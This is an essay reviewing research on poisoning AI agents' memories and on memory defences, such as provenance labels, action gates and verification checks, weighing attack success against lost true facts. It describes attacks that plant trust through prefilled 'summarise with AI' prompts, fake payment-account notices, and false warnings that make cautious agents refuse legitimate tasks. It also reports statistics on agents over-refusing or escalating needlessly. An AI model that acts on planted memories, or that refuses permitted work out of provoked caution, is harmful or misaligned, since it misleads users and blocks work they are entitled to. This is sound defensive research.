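Rates also vary between sites. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular domains and higher rates on those ranked between 100,000 and a million. Rates were raised for job listings, shopping and web hosting, even on some popular sites, and comparatively low for banking and air travel. A system that reads job advertisements should therefore use a different p from one that reads bank websites.

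Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) documents attempts to change the memories of AI assistants. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies. The links sit behind buttons that offer to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt that asks for the summary and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, some in health and finance. Ready-made tools make such buttons easy to add to a website.

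These prompts matter for trust-earning filters because they are designed to plant the trust itself. An assistant that stores one may favour whatever the company publishes. Microsoft says the trust could also spread to comments that strangers post on the company's site. Its report shows that the attack is in use but gives no rate, because it omits how many links the researchers examined, how many users clicked, and how many memories changed.

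Evidence about particular topics is mostly anecdotal. Triedman and colleagues report that moderators of Reddit forums on medical supplements have acknowledged attempts to manipulate AI systems through posts there. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes Reddit moderators and Wikipedia editors who see their sites flooded with promotional content meant to influence AI answers. For a question about supplements, p could be thousands of times higher than the web average, but nobody has measured it.

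A company could try to measure its own rate by calling about every notice for a while. If n notices all turn out to be genuine, the highest base rate compatible with this at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or about 3/n. After 50 genuine notices the limit is 5.8%, which is still above the example's break-even point of 4.8%. Getting it below 1% takes about 300 notices, which a small firm might not receive in years. Notices that the agent refuses without a check don't count towards n, so a company that starts by refusing everything never learns whether it needed to.

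### Attackers respond to the policy

Even a good measurement can go out of date, because attackers choose targets partly by what works. Google says attackers weigh costs against benefits, and that AI systems used to be unreliable at carrying out malicious actions even when an injection succeeded. Agents have since become more capable, and attackers can use them to automate their own work. Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, though it gives no absolute numbers. Khodayari and colleagues searched pages from October 2025, so their count may already be too low.

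A simple game shows how a company's policy can affect p. Suppose an attacker spends k on each attempt and gains V if the agent accepts the lie. The company checks a share s of new claims, and a check always exposes a lie. An attack is then worthwhile if (1 − s)V > k, so deterring it requires

s ≥ 1 − k/V.

If an attempt costs $1 and a success brings $10,000, the company can leave at most one claim in 10,000 unchecked to keep attacks unprofitable. But once the attacks stop, the calls no longer prevent any losses, and the company is tempted to make fewer. If it does, attacks become profitable again.

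The two sides reach a balance when neither gains by changing its behaviour. The company must then be indifferent between accepting a claim and checking it, so pL = c and the base rate p is c/L. With c = 1 and L = 100, the base rate is 1%. It is slightly surprising that this rate doesn't depend on the attacker's costs. If attacks become cheaper, the company has to check more claims, but the share of lies stays the same. Cheaper checks reduce that share.

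The game fits an attacker who studies one company over many attempts. An attacker who sends the same fake notice to thousands of companies responds to their average behavior, which one careful company hardly affects. For that company, p is roughly fixed, and the accept, refuse or ask rule applies unchanged. But when an operator's memory system runs in thousands of companies, its default settings are part of what the attacker responds to.

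An attacker can exploit a policy that reacts to p. In the running example, a company that can't call its suppliers to check should refuse all notices once more than 4.8% of them are fake. If it receives 40 genuine notices a year, three fakes are enough to exceed that threshold. An attacker who wants payments to keep going to an old account could send those three without expecting the agent to believe any of them. If the company can call its suppliers, the same attack only forces it to make three more calls.

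## What do these filters cost when nobody is attacking?

Most papers on memory defences lead with attack success rate, which does not measure how much a defence harms ordinary use. A memory that refuses every new entry scores as well as one that blocks only false ones. Karunanidhi therefore considers attack success rate the wrong primary metric and prefers utility retained, which also falls when a defence makes the memory useless.

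Researchers test defences on ordinary traffic by measuring the change in accuracy, or in tasks completed, when they switch the defence on. They also report the false quarantine rate, the share of a defence's decisions that block or drop legitimate information, and token overhead, the extra text that models have to process. Some studies count how often the agent has to involve its user. The losses in performance can be large. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) cites a result from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which a detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's success on ordinary tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

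### Four defences on ordinary conversations

Bhowmik's own test used LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations with questions about them. Nobody had planted anything in these conversations, so everything a defence blocked was a false alarm. An agent read the first 150 turns of five conversations, stored memories as it went, and answered 255 questions. Bhowmik ran each defence three times and compared the results with those of the same agent without a defence.

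The pattern search looks for phrases typical of injected commands, and the provenance check blocks turns that don't come from the user. The anomaly detector uses a language model to judge whether each turn looks suspicious. The reranker doesn't filter what is stored, but uses a model at retrieval to judge whether to trust each of the ten memories found. Token overhead here is the number of tokens the defence used divided by the number the undefended agent used.

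| Defence | Change in accuracy (points) | False quarantine rate | Token overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern search | +0.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Provenance check | +0.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Anomaly detector | +4.7 | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Reranker | +0.6 | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| All four | +4.7 | 0.4% at storage, 1.3% at retrieval | 4.5% |

No defence detectably reduced accuracy, but the 95% intervals extend 2.4 to 4.6 points either side of the estimates, so the tests could have missed a loss of a point or two. Bhowmik doesn't count the gains of 4.7 points as a benefit, because blocking one turn changes which memories the agent extracts afterwards. Accuracy on one conversation changed by 9 points even with the provenance check, which blocked nothing.

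The reranker dropped only 169 of the 7,650 memories it judged, but each question depends on ten judgments, and 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. An annotator who didn't know the outcomes examined 50 of the drops, and Bhowmik settled four doubtful cases. Nothing in the content justified 48 of the 50 drops. Of these unjustified drops, 26 removed a memory relevant to the question, but a correct answer became wrong in only three cases.

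An agent can often answer without one relevant memory, perhaps because another contains the same information. But a new fact is in only one memory, so if a supplier announces its new account in one email and the reranker drops the memory of it, the agent has no other source for the account. The small loss of accuracy on LoCoMo is therefore weak evidence of how the reranker affects novel claims.

The false quarantine rate of zero on LoCoMo is no evidence of how much provenance checks hurt performance when there is no attack. LoCoMo's turns have no origin field, and the check treats them all as coming from the user, so it had nothing to block. If the same turns had been labeled as coming from outside, the check would have blocked every one and left the memory empty. Karunanidhi's corpus of untrusted evidence came close to that extreme, and accuracy there fell to 0.042.

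Business email is a harder test. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* reports that a check on recipients flagged all 129 legitimate external emails it examined. A second detector alerts when an agent consults its memory and then sends an email. Together, the two still flagged 45%. If the second detector were used by itself and one session in a hundred were an attack, at most 3.85% of its alarms would be real.

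### Labels shown and labels enforced

Motwani built a test that does include true information from outside documents. A simulated back-office assistant worked through 60 sessions about 20 invented companies. The user stated 20 details directly, such as payout accounts and billing contacts, and another 15 legitimate details appeared only in those documents. In the attack runs, the documents also contained 30 planted items. Ten called for an extra action, ten contradicted something the user had said, and ten supplied a detail the user had never given. Motwani ran this five times with each of six models, then repeated the runs without the planted items to measure the harm the filters do when there is no attack.

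The first of three conditions had no defence, and the memory kept no record of sources. In the second, the model saw a "trusted" or "untrusted" label on each memory but could ignore it. In the third, the runtime (the program around the model) enforced the labels. If an action depended on an untrusted value, the runtime showed the user that value and its source and asked for confirmation. It stored a confirmed value as the user's own statement.

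| Model | Attack success: no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | No attacker, completed without the user: no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
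| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Showing the labels was nearly enough for some models and did little for others. When a request called for an action and only untrusted memories were available, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku used them in none of 566 cases, while Llama used them in 347 of 349. An operator who relies on labels alone needs to know how its model responds to them, and an update may change that response.

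With enforcement and no attacker, every model completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user. The identical figures come from the design of the test. Each of the 15 outside facts cost one exchange with the user, the first time an action depended on it, and there were 105 requests. If d is the number of distinct outside facts the agent acts on and n the number of requests, the share completed without the user is at most

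1 − d/n = 1 − 15/105 ≈ 86%.

If the assistant had handled 1,050 requests that relied on the same 15 facts, the share would have been 98.6%, because each fact needs to be confirmed only once. For a supplier that invoices weekly, one exchange covers years of payments. A company that pays many people once each, such as a publisher with occasional contributors, would need an exchange for nearly every payment.

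When a detail was labeled untrusted, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku prompted the user for it. Llama never did, so the runtime had to interrupt for confirmation about ten times per 100 requests. Confirming a value may be less work for the user than supplying one. If we count confirmed requests as completed, Llama's completion rate is 96% and Terra's is 92%.

Some models also left out genuine information without being told to distrust it. Even without labels, Luna stored none of the eight genuine payout accounts in the outside documents and Haiku stored only three, although both stored most of the contact addresses. As a result, the detail was missing in 5% of Luna's requests and 4% of Haiku's before Motwani added any defence.

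### What merging and expiry do to true facts

For four of the six models in the table, enforcing the labels interrupted the user less than merely showing them, which seems odd. Motwani attributes the difference for Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku to the way the memory merges entries.

Every five sessions, the runtime merged entries about the same topic. When labels were shown but not enforced, a merged entry took the lowest trust level and the earliest expiry date of its parts. Suppose a supplier's email gives an account number, the agent asks the user about it, and the user supplies the same number. The next merge combines the user's answer with the untrusted entry and labels the result untrusted, so the agent asks again. In Gemini's runs, 80 of 155 exchanges with the user were about a detail the user had already supplied. When labels were enforced, the runtime never merged trusted entries with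 untrusted ones, and the user never had to supply the same detail twice.

Untrusted entries also expired after 20 sessions. Expiry limits how long a planted lie stays stored, but it also removes true facts. An agent that works one session per business day would lose an unconfirmed account number after four weeks, too soon to pay a supplier that invoices quarterly. With the defence enforced, the agent could not find the detail it needed in 1% to 7% of requests, depending on the model. Without the defence, this never happened with Sonnet, Gemini or Llama.

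The results may somewhat overstate the filters' effect on true facts, because the runtime marked as untrusted everything the model wrote after reading an outside document in the same session. A system that traced which document influenced which note would mark fewer true facts as untrusted, but Motwani didn't measure how many fewer.

### A user who always knows the answer

One exchange per fact is enough only because Motwani's simulated user always supplies the right value at once. A clerk asked the same question may have to call the supplier and wait. If the clerk instead copies the account number from the email that prompted the question, the system stores it as the user's own statement. If a fraudster sent the email, this does more harm than leaving the question unanswered, because the number is no longer labeled untrusted.

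The test also omits facts that change. All 15 outside facts filled gaps, so the test covers the newly hired supplier but not the long-standing one that has moved to another bank. When a trusted and an untrusted memory were both in view and the model used one of them, it used the trusted one in all 990 cases. The enforced rules also rank a value stated by the user above any other. This suggests that the agent would pay the long-standing supplier's old account without asking, as in Louck's design. A count of interruptions would not include that error.

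### Strict rules for memories with several sources

The lowest-trust rule for merging can do far more damage than it did in Motwani's test. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses 350 pairs of histories. Both histories in a pair lead to the same memory, for example that the user lives in Seattle. In one, the user says so, and in the other, the claim comes only from a tool, an outside document or the assistant. The agent then gets a request that depends on the claim, and it should act only if the claim came from the user.

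The table gives averages over seven models.

| Labels on the memory | Acted when the user had stated the claim | Acted when the user had not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 50.3% |
| Correct | 53.9% | 5.8% |
| Least permissive label of any source in the history | 5.1% | 5.1% |

The last rule gives a memory the same standing as the lowest-ranked source in the stretch of history that produced it, even if that source had nothing to do with the claim. Almost all of the remaining 5.1% comes from GPT-5.4 mini, which often ignored the labels and acted in about 35% of cases of both kinds. The other six models almost never acted, regardless of who had made the claim.

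Better labelling avoids this loss. In a complete pipeline, where a model predicted which message supported each memory, unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero while task success stayed at about 40%. But the benchmark defines task success as acting on what the user said. Acting on an outside claim counts as an error even if the claim is true, so rejecting a true outside claim counts as a success for the defence.

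Zhan and colleagues also found that, before any defence was applied, the systems stored 61.5% of the claims when the user stated them, but only 26.0% when the claims came from the other sources. These figures cover 49 combinations of models and memory-writing instructions. Memory systems may therefore discard many new outside facts regardless of which filter the operator adds later.

*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) studied permissions without an attacker. In one case, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer, then limits the permission to lunches. Later, a purchasing record that has no power to grant permission lists the caterer under lunches and reception refreshments. The model that maintains the memory copies that listing into the permission, and a second model orders refreshments that nobody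 authorised.

One remedy they tried was a source filter that keeps a stored permission only if every source it cites is entitled to grant permissions. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate ones fell from 93.1% to 53.2%. The average conceals very different results:

| Field | Legitimate actions, before and after | Unauthorised actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | 96.2% → 12.8% | 26.7% → 7.0% |
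| Finance | 98.8% → 28.0% | 45.8% → 1.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 88.4% → 88.4% | 10.5% → 10.5% |

The filter deleted valid permissions because they also cited a colleague's message. In cybersecurity, the filter changed nothing because no stored permission cited a source it would reject. Most of the errors there came from failed updates, which left old permissions in place, and those permissions cited good sources.

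The lost permissions were valid and came from people entitled to grant them, so the cold-start dilemma doesn't really explain these losses. A rule that required at least one entitled source for each part of a permission might have kept more of them. Rebuilding the memory from the complete history every three sessions also did much better. On average over the three fields, it cut unauthorised actions from 27.7% to 4.3% and raised legitimate actions slightly, from 94.5% to 96.0%, but the model that maintained the memory had to read up to three times as much text. Rebuilding works because the history contains the right answer, so it would not help an agent find out who owns a new bank account, which the history would not show.

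### When a defence appears to be free

Zang, Cao and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory*. Their framework, MEMGAUGE, separately varies what an agent writes to memory, how it manages stored records and what it retrieves. They tested 11 models on questions from LongMemEval and LoCoMo, with and without a planted record that supported a wrong answer.

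Changing the policy for managing records changed accuracy by only 3% to 5% when there was no attack, but it changed attack success by up to 62%. One policy quarantines records from sources marked untrusted. Another quarantines a new record if its numbers conflict with those in an existing trusted record. A third keeps only records that match verified outcomes, such as a tool's results, and relies on this feedback being complete and correct.

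However, the helpful facts were unlikely to trigger these policies. They arrived in benign interactions, evidently from sources not marked untrusted, since quarantining untrusted sources hardly affected accuracy. The rest of the memory was unrelated to the question, so the helpful facts didn't contradict any stored values. If a supplier emailed a new account number, the first policy would quarantine the message because of its source and the second because of the number. The results therefore show that the policies reduce accuracy little when facts come from trusted channels, but they are weak evidence about facts from other channels.

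The retrieval experiment comes closer to the cold-start dilemma. Zang and colleagues gave the helpful and the harmful record the same probability of reaching the model. As they raised that probability, clean accuracy climbed from 10–25% to 43–70%, and attack success from 5–18% to 34–64%. A filter that can't tell true new information from false likewise lets both through at the same rate. The design guaranteed that both records would reach the model more often, but the experiment measured how much this affected accuracy and attack success.

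Filtering at the writing stage affected accuracy and attack success less symmetrically. A model ranked the parts of each interaction by usefulness, and the system stored only the top share. With about half stored, accuracy was already 20–42% and attack success was generally below 10%. When the system stored everything, attack success reached 37–64%. In these experiments, a good ranking therefore made the system somewhat safer with a moderate loss of accuracy. When the system stored a random half of the parts, accuracy was 16% for the model tested, compared with 43–47% when a model did the ranking.

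### The user's attention

Most of the defences that keep new facts usable rely on asking a person about them. Each question takes time, and asking too many may make the answers worthless.

*Let the Agent Do It?*, the survey of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. This matters for any system that turns an approval into lasting trust, as Motwani's does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched off the prompts or otherwise approved everything automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt displayed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Because the reports cover only cases where damage occurred, they can't show how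 often a careful refusal prevented it.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) observed 113 people without a software background as they supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying travel insurance. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the unrequested ones. In a second group, where a model approved some routine actions for them, the figure was 46%. A third group first wrote rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

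Fewer prompts therefore did not make people more careful. The third group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but this did not reliably save time once the time spent writing rules was included. The study took about 11 minutes, which is too short to show the effects of months of prompts.

Motwani's main security figures assume a user who approves one planted value in ten. This assumption matters most for Llama, which readily proposes planted values. Attacks on Llama succeeded in 10.0% of cases if the user approved 30% of the planted values it proposed, and in 15.3% if the user approved half. These rates are close to what we would expect if the only lies to reach the user were those that filled a gap in what the system knew. Such lies made up a third of the planted items, so approving half of them would give a success rate of about 17%. The user's own statements block lies that contradict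 them, so the system mainly needs a careful user to catch lies about things it knows nothing about.

Yan's participants approved unrequested actions at rates near or above the top of Motwani's range. But a false account number in a confirmation prompt is harder to notice than an unrequested purchase, because it looks like any other account number.

Designers can reduce the number of questions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes endorsing untrusted data from approving an individual action. One endorsement can cover several later actions, like the reusable approvals in PerMIT. Its planner also knows the security rules in advance, so it can choose steps that don't require the user. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. Each agent can ask the person, search past records or continue with other parts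 of its task. A rule that took all the waiting questions into account cost 18% to 31% less than three standard rules for when to ask. Searching past records wouldn't help verify a new bank account, however, because they would contain only the old one.

### Caution that an attacker can provoke

Attackers can exploit an agent that is quick to stop and ask. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) placed false compliance warnings, labeled as coming from an unverified outside source, in documents that agents read while doing legitimate work. The official records showed no restriction. Across 51 pairs, Xiao measured how often an agent completed a task without the warning but failed it with the warning. With an ordinary prompt, this happened in 9.8% of pairs for Gemini 3 Flash, 21.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 27.5% for GPT-5.4. When the prompt told the agent to put caution first, the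 rates rose to 86.3%, 64.7% and 41.2%, respectively.

When there were no false warnings, Gemini completed 96% of tasks under either prompt. An operator who tested only ordinary use would therefore miss the problem and conclude that the extra caution did no harm.

To remedy this, Xiao has the agent check a warning against official records or the document itself before stopping. In 15 document-analysis tasks with false warnings, this raised completion from 13% to 100% for Gemini and from 27% to 100% for DeepSeek, but only from 33% to 73% for GPT-5.4. The experimenter supplied the provenance labels, and a real system would need a way to authenticate them.

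The rule also requires the agent to proceed if nothing supports an unverified warning. This is right for the false warnings in the test. But if a stranger gave an early warning that a supplier's mailbox had been hijacked, no official record could confirm it yet, so an agent following the rule would go ahead with the payment. Xiao tested true warnings from low-trust sources in a small control with confidential data, but there the document itself contained the data, which confirmed the warning.

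| Study | What it varied | What it measured | New outside truths present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhowmik | Four memory defences | Accuracy, false quarantines, tokens | No; every turn counted as the user's |
| Motwani | No labels, labels shown or labels enforced; six models | Attack success, requests completed without the user | Yes, 15 per run, all filling gaps |
| Zhan and colleagues | Source of a claim and its label | Authorised and unauthorised actions | Possibly, but acting on one counted as an error |
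| Cerruti and colleagues | How agents update and filter stored permissions | Legitimate and unauthorised actions | No; valid permissions came from entitled people |
| Zang and colleagues | Writing, management and retrieval; 11 models | Accuracy without an attack, attack success | New facts, but evidently not from untrusted sources |
| Yan | Who decides on an agent's actions | Approvals, prompts, time | No; people judged actions, not facts |
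| Xiao | Cautious prompts and checks on warnings | Tasks completed despite false warnings | Only true warnings that the document itself confirmed |

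## Does any design escape the trade-off?

To escape the trade-off, a design would have to accept every new truth at once, reject every new lie, and spend no time or effort getting outside evidence. A filter that waits for supporting evidence fails the first condition, and one that has a clerk phone the supplier fails the third.

No filter can meet all three conditions when truths and lies look alike. By the limit on filters from earlier, the rates at which a filter accepts truths and lies differ by at most d, the total variation distance between what it observes in the two cases. Its two error rates add up to one minus that difference, so

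share of truths refused + share of lies accepted ≥ 1 − d.

Both error rates can be zero only if d = 1, meaning no genuine notice could look like a fake. When fakes closely copy genuine notices, d is close to zero, and the two error rates add up to about 100% however the filter works. Track records, channel labels and consistency scores are all part of the filter's input, so they help only if they differ between genuine and fake notices.

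In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same reasoning to judge their own system fairly. Before an agent's first check, an outdated memory and one that is still correct can give it identical information, so any policy must treat the two alike. The researchers therefore compare their system with an ideal planner that has the same information, not with one that knows the truth.

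A filter can do better when truths and lies differ somewhat, but its designer still has to choose between errors. Louck had a language model score memories from 0 to 100 for how malicious they seemed, and varied the score at which the system blocked them. The best setting that kept every legitimate action let 25.9% of laundering attacks succeed, compared with 55.6% at the most permissive setting. Reducing attack success to 3.7% prevented two thirds of the legitimate actions, and reducing it to zero prevented all of them. The test included only 81 attacks and 27 legitimate actions.

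A designer can improve on this trade-off in three ways: bringing in new evidence, limiting what an unproven claim can affect, or making mistakes reversible. New evidence increases d. The other two leave d unchanged but reduce the harm from accepting a lie.

### Checking with the outside world

Wang and colleagues' system, AMV-Guard, decides which memories to check when an agent is about to act. It lists the premises of the proposed action, for example that an account belongs to a certain supplier, and estimates how likely each premise is to be wrong. Then it works out whether each available check could change the decision. A check that couldn't is worthless, however uncertain the memory is. After each check, AMV-Guard updates its estimates and decides whether to check again, proceed, abstain or ask the agent for a new plan.

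Suppose a premise is false with probability 0.06, abstaining costs 5, and a check costs 1 and gives the right result 95% of the time. If acting on a false premise costs θ, the expected costs are

- 0.06θ for proceeding without a check,
- 1 + 0.52 + 0.003θ for checking and following the result,
- 5 for abstaining.

The 0.52 covers cases in which the check returns a bad result and the agent abstains, and 0.003θ covers lies that the check wrongly confirms. Proceeding is best when θ is below about 27, checking is best between 27 and 1,160, and abstaining is best above that. Wang and colleagues prove that a single imperfect check always leads to such thresholds, although the middle range can be empty if the check is expensive. A very large payment therefore needs a better check or a second independent one.

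In tests on ToolSandbox, a simulated set of tools for an assistant, carrying out every proposed action did harm in 66.7% of cases. Running every available check reduced this to 23.7%. AMV-Guard reduced it to zero, carried out every safe action and used 38% fewer resources on checks than the system that ran them all. A simplified version did less well in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, where 7.9% of cases ended in harm and the agent carried out only 70.5% of the safe actions. These tests mainly involved outdated memories, so they provide little evidence of how well the estimates would work against an attacker who writes memories to look reliable.

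How much a check reveals depends on where the answer comes from. A live system holds the current fact. If an agent queries a user's music service for the number of playlists, the result of 20 exposes the planted memory of 15. A registry is a separate record that somebody has to update, so it can be out of date. A bank can tell the company who owns a new account on the day the account opens, while the company's supplier register may list the old account for weeks.

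A live ownership check lets the agent get both cases involving a long-standing supplier right, because the business already knows the supplier's legal name and phone number. A newly hired supplier is harder to verify. If the supplier's name comes from the same email as the account number, a fraudster can give the name of a company he controls, and the bank will correctly confirm that this company owns the account. The check works only if the business had already recorded whom it hired when the email arrived, for instance in a signed contract.

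Some claims can't be checked against any record, such as what two people agreed on the phone or a supplier's intention to close a branch next year. The agent can ask the people concerned, but if they also made the claim, their answer adds little beyond confirming who sent it. When no available check covers a premise, AMV-Guard abstains if acting on it would be too risky.

### When a memory is the only evidence

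Kwon's *Manufactured Confidence* (June 2026) examines how language models treat a doubtful memory when they have no other information. An agent receives requests for access to a system and can grant, deny or escalate them to a person. One user, Alice, is only allowed to view material, but the agent's memory lists her as an administrator. When given no warning, each of five models wrongly granted 77% of the requests.

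Kwon tried two warnings. One was a tag marking the memory as unverified, and the other was an instruction not to trust the memory and to escalate any request that depended on it. The instruction prevented every wrong grant, but the agent also escalated every request when the memory was correct. The table shows the tag's results.

| Model | Wrong grants when the memory was false | Needless escalations when it was correct |
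|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 0% |

The models that paid attention to the tag when the memory was false also paid attention to it when the memory was true, as we should expect, since the tag was the same in both cases. Similarly, the most cautious models Motwani tested questioned both genuine and planted facts.

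Kwon then gave three of the models access to an official directory of access rights. They decided every request correctly without escalating any, whether the memory was true or false. Even without a warning, the agent followed the directory when it contradicted the memory.

This is good evidence that models use a reliable second source when they have one. But the directory was always right, so the agent could have ignored its memory. If Alice had become an administrator that morning and the directory still listed her old rights, an agent that followed the directory would have denied her access. The result therefore applies to new facts only if they reach the second source as quickly as they reach the agent.

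Kwon also tested a simpler remedy, instructing the model that writes the memories to keep any doubts the speaker expressed. Wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, while escalations rose from 35% to 70%. The remedy is worth using, but the agent still acted on statements that the user had made with confidence, so a liar can get around it by sounding certain. Agents accepted a false claim attributed to "the system of record" as readily as a bare assertion.

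### Showing agents both sides of a conflict

When two stored facts conflict, many systems choose one by date or score and pass only that one to the agent, so the agent doesn't receive evidence that is already in memory. Khan and colleagues tested an alternative in the same November 2026 study in which their write gate failed to reject planted facts.

Their store finds retrieved facts that share a subject and a relation but have different objects, such as "Anna lives in Leeds" and "Anna lives in York". It ranks these by whether a later fact has replaced them, then by date, trust score and number of writers. Three agents debating a question received only the top-ranked fact in one condition, and the whole set in the other, including who wrote each fact and how much support it had. Both conditions used the same limit on retrieved text.

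Showing the whole set raised the F1 score from 0.116 to 0.456 and cut successful attacks from 22 to 7 out of 122, at almost the same cost. The success rate of attacks fell by only 12 percentage points, so much of the gain in accuracy must have come from questions the agents had answered wrongly without repeating the lie. They probably did better on those because they could now see the true answer.

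The effect depended on what the search returned. At first, Khan and colleagues limited the search to 40 candidate facts, and three quarters of the planted contradictions never reached the agents. The gain on attacked questions was only 0.084. They got the larger result after raising the limit to 200. On a second set of questions, based on Wikipedia articles, the score rose by 0.111 where a conflict had appeared. Successful attacks fell from 3 to 2 out of 67, a change too small to mean much. All the runs used one language model.

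The comparison also makes the method look better than it is. Every planted claim was false and was dated 30 days after the true one, so a store that preferred recent claims ranked the false one first. A store that always preferred the oldest claim would have defeated this attack, but it would also have rejected every genuine change. Because the newer claim was always false, the experiment doesn't show whether agents that see both versions would choose the newer one when it is right. The agents could also see that the false claims came from a writer who took no part in the debate, which would be equally true of an honest newcomer's claims.

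For a long-standing supplier, displaying the conflict is still clearly better than hiding it, because the accounts agent would see the old and new accounts together and could have a clerk call the supplier. But this requires an earlier account to compare against. If a fraudster's account is the only one on file for a new supplier, the conflict set has one member, and the agent gets the same text in both conditions. Li and colleagues found that models nearly always repeat a lone false belief. Khan and colleagues' system also ignores relations that can have several values, so a false extra contact for a supplier would not count as a conflict.

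A store could at least flag for the agent that it has no earlier account for this supplier. The flag wouldn't distinguish an honest new supplier from a fraudster, but it would show which payments most need an outside check.

### Letting a claim inform answers but not actions

A system can use a claim before anyone has verified it. *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (2026) divides memory into confirmed facts, claims awaiting verification, and a history of superseded and rejected records. If the system defers a new account number, it keeps the old one in force and the new one available for a later decision. If it accepts the new number, it moves the old one to the history. Few memory systems work like this. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that current research barely includes a separate step for validating records between storage and use.

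An action gate adds a firmer limit. It is a check outside the model that decides whether a remembered value may drive a consequential action. Gates such as Louck's base this decision on the channel a claim came through. Karunanidhi observes that a system can label claims by channel because this doesn't require knowing what is true, and that a defence built on these labels can't be complete for the same reason.

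PerMIT, a system by Jiang and colleagues, restricts unproven claims further because its main model never reads untrusted memory. A second model searches that memory. Because the memory may be too long for any model to read at once, the second model starts with only the search instruction and a short description of the memory, then prints one slice at a time and passes oversized blocks to further model calls.

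An action gate treats a newly hired supplier and a fraudster posing as one the same way. The agent can tell a clerk what account number arrived, but it can't pay that account until someone vouches for it. The gate also stops a fraudster from diverting a long-standing supplier's payments. If the supplier really has changed banks, the agent keeps paying the old account until someone vouches for the new one.

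The remaining danger is that people act on what the agent tells them. If a clerk asks for the supplier's account number and types the answer into the bank's website, there is no tool call for the gate to stop. Louck excludes this case from TMA-NM's guarantee and reports that planted memories still biased answers at a high rate under every defence tested, including TMA-NM. The system can show where a claim came from, which helps if the clerk reads the label and knows how to respond.

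Some attackers only want to influence the agent's answer. The companies that Microsoft caught planting themselves as "trusted sources" in AI assistants wanted recommendations, not payments. Someone who chooses a clinic or a supplement because of a planted memory is harmed even though the agent took no action. Gates on actions are therefore a good defence for an accounts department but a weak one for a service that mainly gives advice.

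### Setting a deadline on unproven claims

A system can also limit how long an unproven claim has influence. StepLearn does this by letting an agent use a new rule for the rest of one episode. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, apply a time limit to document collections that keep receiving new material. A new document is searchable immediately, but if a verifier hasn't approved it by the deadline, the system hides it. A separate scheduler enforces the deadline, so a backlog at the verifier can't extend it. The time for which an unverified document stays visible is at most

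T + δ,

where T is the permitted period and δ the delay before searches stop returning the document.

When the verifier had a heavy backlog, a one-second deadline cut the median number of poisoned search results from 34 to 7. Checking every document before showing it would have cut the number to zero, but honest documents would have waited 6.3 seconds instead of appearing within 3 milliseconds. The median was 1 with a deadline of 0.15 seconds, 3 with 0.3 seconds and 14 with 2 seconds. The designer is still choosing how many poisoned results to accept in return for showing new documents quickly.

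Honest documents also disappeared from searches after they had first appeared. In the tests with synthetic data, this happened to all six honest documents in each workload because the verifier didn't reach them before the deadline. Five came back within the test period, after a median gap of 5.3 seconds.

A deadline doesn't make the verifier more accurate. Xu and colleagues' detector missed 63 of 192 poisoned documents and refused 65 of 320 honest ones. It caught 4 of 64 in an attack they hadn't designed it to detect. The missed documents would have stayed visible after the deadline. An hour of provisional trust would also be long enough for a fraudster who needs only one payment, so this approach suits news feeds better than bank details.

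### Undoing a mistake

Accepting new claims is less risky if an operator can take back a false claim and everything that followed from it. This first requires a record of where each memory came from. At the end of each run, Motwani retracted every document that contained a planted item. None of the planted items the agent had saved remained in memory when they had source labels, but 67% to 93% remained without labels, because the agent's notes didn't record which document each item came from.

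*memorywire* (2026) reports a similar advantage on a benchmark for repairing poisoned memories. Deleting entries from untrusted sources was the best of seven procedures, with a recovery score of 0.64. Tools that search for suspicious content scored 0.036, barely better than doing nothing. No automatic procedure worked on a malicious instruction inside a genuine memory from a trusted source, because deleting the instruction would also have deleted the true fact beside it.

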